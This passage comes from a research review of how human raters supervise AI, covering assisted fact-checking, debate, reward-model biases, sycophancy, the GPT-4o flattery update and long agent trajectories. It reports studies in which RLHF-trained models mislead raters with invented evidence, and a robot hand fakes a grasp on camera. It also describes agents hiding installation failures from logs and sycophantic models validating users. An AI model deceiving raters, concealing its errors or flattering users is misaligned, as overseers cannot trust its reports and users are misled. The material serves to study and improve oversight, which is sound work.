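of the time, so the developer would do better to use the AI's answers directly. By the same arithmetic, verdicts lead to better ratings than quotes only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and above about 76% the AI alone beats both. There is almost no range in which showing the verdict is the best choice.

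### When raters gain experience

AI help that works for raters when they are beginners may not work for them later. In Jain and colleagues' third wave of experiments, raters without help had become more accurate, and showing raters the selected quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

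Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked. The combined accuracy was 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% when they saw quotes and 88.9% when they saw the full output. A developer who tested the full output only on beginners would have seen no harm to overall accuracy, and could have kept using it while it made experienced raters worse.

All these results are for short factual claims that people can look up. The sentences came from a chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024. A newer fact-checker might leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

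### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose questions that most people cannot answer from general knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

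In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still lower than the AI's. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. This half reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant benefit.

The arguments did make people more cautious. After the chat, those who had read them multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5.0 in the other group. They were also right more often when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

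The researchers also read 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the AI contradicting itself, combined information from several of its replies, or did both.

The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written.

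Freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. They would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer. Their research took about 1,700 hours in total if everyone used the full 20 minutes. The list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to help.

People in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many correct details, and someone who confirms three of them may become surer of the conclusion even though none of them supports it.

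This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out that a question that misleads an AI may also lead people to misleading web pages, whether or not they have seen the AI's answer. Ten people did the research without AI help and were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether the AI's answers made people's research better or worse.

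### Why two sources can beat one without any checking

Recchia and colleagues also had an explanation for the more encouraging results Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022. They reanalysed the data and found that people who got an exam question right had written fewer messages to the chatbot than people who got it wrong, with averages of 4.5 and 5.6. When Bowman's team repeated the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

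This strategy can work well even if nobody checks anything. Suppose a person feels sure about 40% of the questions and gets 95% of those right. For the rest, the person accepts the answer of a chatbot that is right 65% of the time. Together they score

$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 65\% = 77\%$$

The chatbot alone would score 65%, and the person alone, guessing among four options on the unfamiliar questions, would score 53%. The advantage of combining them disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

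The message counts are only indirect evidence that people used the strategy, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reading questions in the same study showed no such pattern.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether the DeepMind results extend beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain was lead author on both and one of two first authors on the DeepMind study, so the experiments are not fully independent of it.

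Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared human raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between the model and the raters by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

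One obstacle was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been only 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The other obstacle was finding those questions. On the tests of deception, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't show where people should step in.

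The team also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers to some of the questions it was least sure about, with a short explanation of each answer. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

In another design, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. This seemed to help with long documents and web searches but not with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI asked questions about gardening instead of asking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which raters were supposed to find out.

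In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included unsafe plans by AI agents, biased answers and lies. The raters' majority was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time.

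None of the practical methods came close. The researchers tested rules that used confidence to choose between the person's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of tasks, raters, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two alone. They also tried choosing by the content of the item. This recovered more of the cases where people were right, but replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones.

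The forms of help had another drawback. One group of raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order and weren't told how confident it was. Another group worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had already mostly answered.

| Accuracy of the raters' majority | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
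| All items, smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters with help did better on the items the AI got right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, for instance, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless, although it had removed much of the reason for using human raters.

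Listing the answers in random order did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying and 16% on a test about emotional intelligence.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove the help caused these differences. Also, on two of the eight sets of tasks, the assistants could not search the web, while the models that produced the AI answers in the comparison could. Still, the pattern agrees with the DeepMind study, in which verdicts caused the same kind of harm in a more controlled comparison.

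### Debate with people who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues ran a more encouraging experiment. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate written by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debate had three turns of up to 100 words each.

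The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore seems to have come from hearing the opposing case, not just from reading more about the subject.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a judge who gave up a false belief and then guessed would also have improved. The comparison group started higher, so it had less room to improve this way. Accuracy of 57.6% is also poor for training data, though it reached 65.3% when several judges voted and the more confident ones counted for more.

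The result is compatible with the DeepMind study, in which the two opposite outputs failed to help raters. Those raters could search the web and were usually right before they had any help, while the judges in the debate experiment often held a false belief that an opposing argument could correct. Debate may therefore be more useful for correcting misconceptions than for answering questions that a rater can look up.

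### Choices for a rating tool

A developer should first compare raters who use a rating tool with both unaided raters and the AI alone. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the chatbot improved people's accuracy by 16 points, but they were still less accurate than the AI. The comparison requires items with reference labels, and the developer should report results separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong. If raters with the tool do worse than unaided raters on the items the AI gets wrong, the tool is keeping them from correcting the AI's mistakes.

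For factual questions, the evidence favours showing raters quotes and sources without a verdict. Some raters should keep working without help, so the developer notices when raters' experience has made the tool useless or harmful. Short arguments for both sides are worth testing where raters are likely to share a misconception.

Dividing items by confidence makes sense only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. The developer can check this on one set of items and then confirm the threshold on another. People should also judge a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident, because otherwise no one would catch its confident mistakes.

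Another precaution is to record a rater's own answer before showing the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), in which people and AI models infer facts about speakers from what they say, did this to keep the AI from influencing people's first judgments. The AI's labels then revealed some cases that people had overlooked, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

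If raters answer before they see the AI's help, the developer has an independent judgment to use when a rater later changes a right answer to a wrong one. That judgment is valuable because people are less likely than another AI to make the same mistakes as the AI. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. Answering first doesn't prevent over-reliance, though. The participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues gave their own estimates first and still moved towards the AI's wrong answers.

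### An assistant that is trained to mislead

In these experiments, researchers never trained an assistant to mislead the people it was helping. The DeepMind fact-checker's mistakes were unintended. The single advisers in the debate experiment argued for false statements half the time, but only because researchers instructed them to.

The closest test, which Leike described, used grade-school math problems. OpenAI researchers trained one model to write correct solutions, another to write wrong solutions that looked correct, and a small third model to tell them apart. They then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether solutions were right. As the models' training went on, people became more accurate and faster. But the deceptive model wrote some of the solutions and did not advise the people judging them, and the problems were easy enough for people to solve themselves.

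A deceptive assistant could defeat even the help that worked best. The DeepMind system checked that every quote came word for word from a search result, but not that the quotes were selected fairly. For the claim about the Eiffel Tower, an assistant could show three accurate quotes about the opening of the Empire State Building and leave out the Chrysler Building. Looking for contradictions, which worked for many people in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, would fail if the assistant kept its story consistent.

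Leike has proposed testing oversight with models trained to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. Researchers could train the raters' assistant in a similar way, rewarding it whenever a rater makes a mistake on an item with a known answer. The developer could then compare raters who used that assistant with raters who had no help, to estimate how much damage a dishonest assistant could do through the same tool.

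## Finding out when raters reward appearance over substance

Answers can mislead raters even when nobody has trained a model to deceive. A rater sees at once that an answer is long, tidy, confident or friendly, but may need ten minutes to find out whether it is true. If raters sometimes judge by first impressions instead of checking, training makes those qualities more common, whether or not the answers improve.

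### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a gap of 0.2 between their scores. If the answers differ in no other way that affects the reward, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 changes the odds of agreement to

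$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 1.85$$

The policy now agrees with the false belief 65% of the time. A developer could easily miss the raters' 55% leaning, because telling it from an even split would take about 400 comparisons of exactly this kind.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training increases agreement with false beliefs if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same calculation would give 7% agreement after training.

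Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without causing this problem if they firmly reject the worst flattery, because a lopsided vote moves the scores much more than a narrow one. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The average score gap is then about −0.09, slightly in favour of correction.

The researchers tested public reward models on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that gave in scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement with the user more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The prompts were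 designed to pressure the model, so the 30–40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters show a small preference for longer answers in recent data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish the two.

Reward models can exaggerate such leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers used a list format, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait and had both models and people judge them. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one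 60.1% of the time.

People favoured the structured answers about as much as the reward models did. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. So a reward model's preference for jargon does not show that raters share it. If jargon was slightly more common in winning answers, the model may have learned to give it far more weight than the raters did.

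*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists smaller cues that can raise a score, including bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs.

Efforts to remove reward models' preference for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. An older model did not reliably score the correct answer above the wrong one at normal length, but usually did once the correct answer was padded. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to discourage wordiness, and padding the correct answer made these models more likely to score the wrong one higher.

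All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and they scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than with doubt. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right. InstructGPT hedged too much when its raters were told to reward humility, so confidence is another trait that developers can push too far in either direction.

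There is less direct evidence about what raters do as their work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written errors as credible. Three people are too few to tell how common this is, and the tasks and forms also changed between rounds.

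### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence on sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed Anthropic's existing comparisons of responses for helpfulness. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters would choose. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the study doesn't show that they preferred flattery to facts in general.

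The newer measurements by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the problem is narrower. The overall leanings were small, as described earlier, and the two responses were most often equally agreeable, in 40% to 70% of comparisons depending on the dataset. Raters also leaned towards agreement when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

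Raters are right to prefer a response that agrees with a true claim, but a reward model may learn from this to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is true. This can happen if most users in the data are right, because agreement and accuracy then usually occur together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so they could not measure the size of this effect. They recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

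Raters may also sincerely like an answer that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic responses rated them as better and more trustworthy. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship they had discussed. A rating collected right after the conversation would measure their satisfaction but not these effects.

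AI judges have the same weakness as human raters, sometimes to a greater degree. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Shapira and colleagues, however, see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or judgments by models.

Written rubrics can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on each of 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that rewarded the opposite qualities. Models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test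 cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite ones. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. The team had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### The dispute over misleading answers

Flattery and padding are fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, which would be a more serious problem.

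In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the raters could do little more than search for relevant parts. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

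The researchers trained two models on the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

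| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first and last rows show the paper's main results, increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Raters also approved more outputs overall, although the share of outputs that were correct barely rose. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

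The trained models' false arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. One program misled its rater this way while passing only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearer and its error was easy to find.

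When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and raters mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the original rewards caused the effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that those flaws were too severe to represent normal practice. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check the argument and could only score how convincing it sounded. The policy received only the beginning of each passage. An AI model compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that 86% to 89% no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so in most cases the policy could only guess an answer and argue for it.

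Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer base model that could handle the length, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from about 50% to more than 70% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or prompts were enough to remove the original pattern.

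They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would have found the repaired model's mistakes more convincing. They also did not retrain the other reading model or the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

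Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage imitates the imperfect supervision found in practice. They had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and they noted that common training software also cuts long inputs. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned the missing text, and that a developer who found it would treat it as a bug.

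The critique doesn't change the finding that raters approved more wrong outputs from the trained models. The experiment therefore still shows that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect errors can become better at hiding them from people. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in a well-run training pipeline, and the 24-point increase should not be used as an estimate for commercial chatbots.

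The programming result is stronger because the reward used in training matched raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as the raters matched one another (0.63). But the experiment included just ten raters, and by the researchers' test, chance alone would produce an average increase this large in their error rates about one time in twenty.

As an inexpensive precaution, a developer can give experts exactly the text that the reward model receives and ask whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. If they can't, training on the reward model's scores is unlikely to make answers more accurate.

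### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model became noticeably worse in a way its users had appeared to like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably favoured agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

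Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' positive response. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

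The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between responses and how much people used the model. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a trial, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' unease was the only evidence in OpenAI's account based on a different kind of judgment.

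Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the decision reflects AI researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over gut feeling. He also suspects that the reward from clicks was too easy to over-optimize. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

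### Testing a reward model on matched pairs

A developer can look for a bias before training by giving the reward model two answers that differ in only one respect. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having an AI model rewrite an answer to add a trait, such as jargon. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change other things too, so the AI model then rewrote the new version to remove the jargon, and the researchers compared the two rewritten answers.

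The next step is to count how often the reward model prefers the version with the trait. A small test can find only large biases. If a reward model preferred jargon in 60 of 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 69%. People may also have good reasons to prefer a trait such as a list, so the right rate isn't always 50%. This is why Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs for each trait, with three judgments per pair.

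Artificial rewrites may not resemble the answers a policy writes. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real votes on Arena. It keeps pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length as a sign of quality will fail this test. But a model that always picks the shorter answer would pass it, so a developer also needs pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win.

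Developers also have to know which traits to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidates automatically. A model proposes explanations for a reward model's scores, and the method discards those that fail when the answers are changed to test them. From 50 pairs, it found six possible weaknesses in one reward model, including a tendency to give higher scores to redundant detail and to polished or prestigious language.

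Correcting a bias is harder than finding it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which a good answer ranked above a worse one that had been given the unwanted trait. Across the five traits, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not originally favored these traits more than people did.

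*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one superficial cue can push training towards another. It also cites earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. Developers should therefore repeat the tests for every trait after each correction, including traits that previously looked fine.

Some biases are harder to correct than others. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a simple pattern from the reward model's internal activity, but the same approach did not work well for sycophancy.

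### Slow review by experts

Matched pairs are less useful when a false argument persuades through well-chosen details, because the argument has no single trait to remove. Finding such arguments takes people with more time and knowledge than the usual raters.

To find out when raters reward appearance over substance, a developer can collect outputs that the reward model scored highly, some from the trained policy and some from the starting model. Experts judge them without knowing which model wrote them, using whatever sources and tools they need. Ordinary raters judge the same outputs under their normal time limits. For each model, the developer then takes the outputs that experts found wrong and calculates how many of them the ordinary raters approved.

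If raters approve 60% of outputs before training and 70% after it, the policy may have become more accurate or just more convincing. If they also approve a larger share of the wrong outputs after training, at least part of the gain in approval probably doesn't reflect better accuracy.

The review takes a lot of expert time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task, a developer would need about 110 wrong outputs from each model. If half of all outputs were wrong, experts would have to check about 440 to find that many, which would take about 440 hours at an hour each. High-scoring outputs are a good place to start because training makes outputs like them more common, but experts also need a random sample to estimate how common the mistakes are.

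High agreement among ordinary raters can't replace expert review, because people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. Wen and colleagues add that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs can be fooled just like a rater. Experts therefore need more time than ordinary raters, as well as more expertise. They should also be free to report problems that no form covers, as OpenAI's testers did.

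### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method OpenAI developed to describe a reward model's preferences in words. A language model writes many candidate rubrics, and an AI judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. A rubric scores higher when the judge's preferences are closer to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write higher-scoring rubrics, and its instructions are updated with what worked in earlier attempts.

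The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

| | Ordinary users | Policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Concrete results count for a lot, even with minor errors | Penalty for invented details and for claiming actions the model didn't take |
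| The user's premise | Accept it rather than question it | Avoid excessive validation |
| Uncertainty | Penalty for too much caution or refusing to guess | A short refusal or a focused question is better than a guess |
| Extra suggestions | Often welcome | Unwelcome if they distract from the request |

Sodhi and colleagues describe the ordinary users' preferences as mildly sycophantic and warn that training on them could repeat the GPT-4o problem. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference between their preferences.

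A rubric is also an imperfect description of a reward model. On new pairs from the ordinary users' data, rubrics correctly predicted about 76% of the choices. A criterion can fit the scores without causing them, so developers should treat each one as a hypothesis to test. For example, they could write matched pairs in which one answer accepts a false premise and the other questions it, and see which scores higher. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet shown that editing a rubric and training on the result would remove an unwanted habit from a policy.

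Sodhi and colleagues also used ARGO on a reward model for web pages, trained on raters' comparisons of how pages looked. The resulting rubrics put content, layout and typography above usability. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. They recommend a separate reward for whether a page works. A program that clicks every button could supply part of that reward, and raters could keep judging the design.

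## Supervising long tasks that raters cannot fully see

A rater can test a web page by clicking its buttons, but often has no such quick way to check the work of an AI agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself, such as by running programs, editing files and sending messages. It may work for hours before it reports back. Its trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results.

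Suppose an agent moves a company's customer database to a new server, and a rater has to judge a trajectory with 600 tool calls and 30,000 lines of output. A serious mistake may appear in only one of those lines, and a rater who finds it still has to check whether a later step fixed it. A single rating for the whole trajectory also doesn't show which actions were good, so training on a good rating makes all 600 actions more likely, including the bad ones. Raters could rate each step, as they did for mathematics, but then they would have to read every step.

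Some consequences do not appear in the trajectory. If the agent changed a setting on a shared machine, the record contains the command but not the trouble it caused in another department. Other consequences appear only after the rater has judged the work. The new server may run well until the monthly backup fails three weeks later, after the developer has already trained on the rater's verdict. And a rater who has never managed a database may not know which commands are dangerous, however long they have to read.

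### The cost of reading everything

A developer might collect 10,000 trajectories, each covering work that would take a professional a day. If a qualified rater needs four hours to review each one properly and costs $100 an hour, reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, and cost $4 million.

The developer could read a random 2% instead, which is 200 trajectories for $80,000. Suppose one task in 500 contains a certain serious fault, such as deleting files without permission. There are then 20 faulty tasks among the 10,000. If people read a share $s$ of the trajectories and notice the fault with probability $d$ when it is in front of them, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ faulty tasks is about

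$$1-(1-s\,d)^m$$

| Trajectories read | Cost | Chance of a catch if readers always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | $80,000 | 33% | 18% |
| 1,000 (10%) | $400,000 | 88% | 64% |
| 1,400 (14%) | $560,000 | 95% | 77% |
| 10,000 (all) | $4 million | 100% | Almost 100% |

The 2% sample would probably miss the fault. Random sampling works much better for common faults, since a fault that affects one task in 20 would appear about ten times among 200 trajectories. It is therefore useful for learning how an agent usually behaves, but unreliable for finding rare disasters.

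### The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

Raters can also misjudge a very short task if they see it from the wrong angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Raters watched it on video, and the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

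The policy could have learned this behavior without any intent to fool people. Some clips showed the hand in front of the ball, raters mistook this for a grasp and approved, and training made such clips more common. The raters had enough time and skill to judge a grasp, and a second camera would probably have shown them whether the hand was holding the ball. OpenAI kept the training method the same and added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

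The announcement doesn't report how often this happened. It is an anecdote, but a useful one, because the cause is so easy to identify.

### When the log is all the rater sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. It assumes that a rater considers what might have produced the visible part and judges the average value of those possibilities. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater.

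Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy's work, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that raters believe it has. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which raters overrate the work and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underrate it. Training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If this leads to a policy other than the truly best one, $J_{\text{obs}}$ has gone up and $J$ has gone down, so the left side has grown. Raters must therefore be overrating the work more, underrating it less, or both.

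Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to make its good work more visible. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

One of their examples is an agent that installs CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install the package normally, install it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, or skip it. These values are made up for illustration. The installation works half the time, and a success always appears in the log and is worth 8 points. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't find out, and skipping the installation is worth 0.

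If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values that log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1.2), or 3.4 points.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the rater suspects 20% of silent logs | If the rater suspects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
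| Installs normally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

With the trusting rater, training favours hiding errors, and this changes only if the rater suspects a hidden failure in more than two-thirds of silent logs. Once the policy always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure. A rater who knew that would value a silent log at −6, and hiding errors at its true value of 1. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are equal for an ideal rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves. Real raters don't know this, but a developer could audit some of the installations and tell raters how often a silent log hid a failure.

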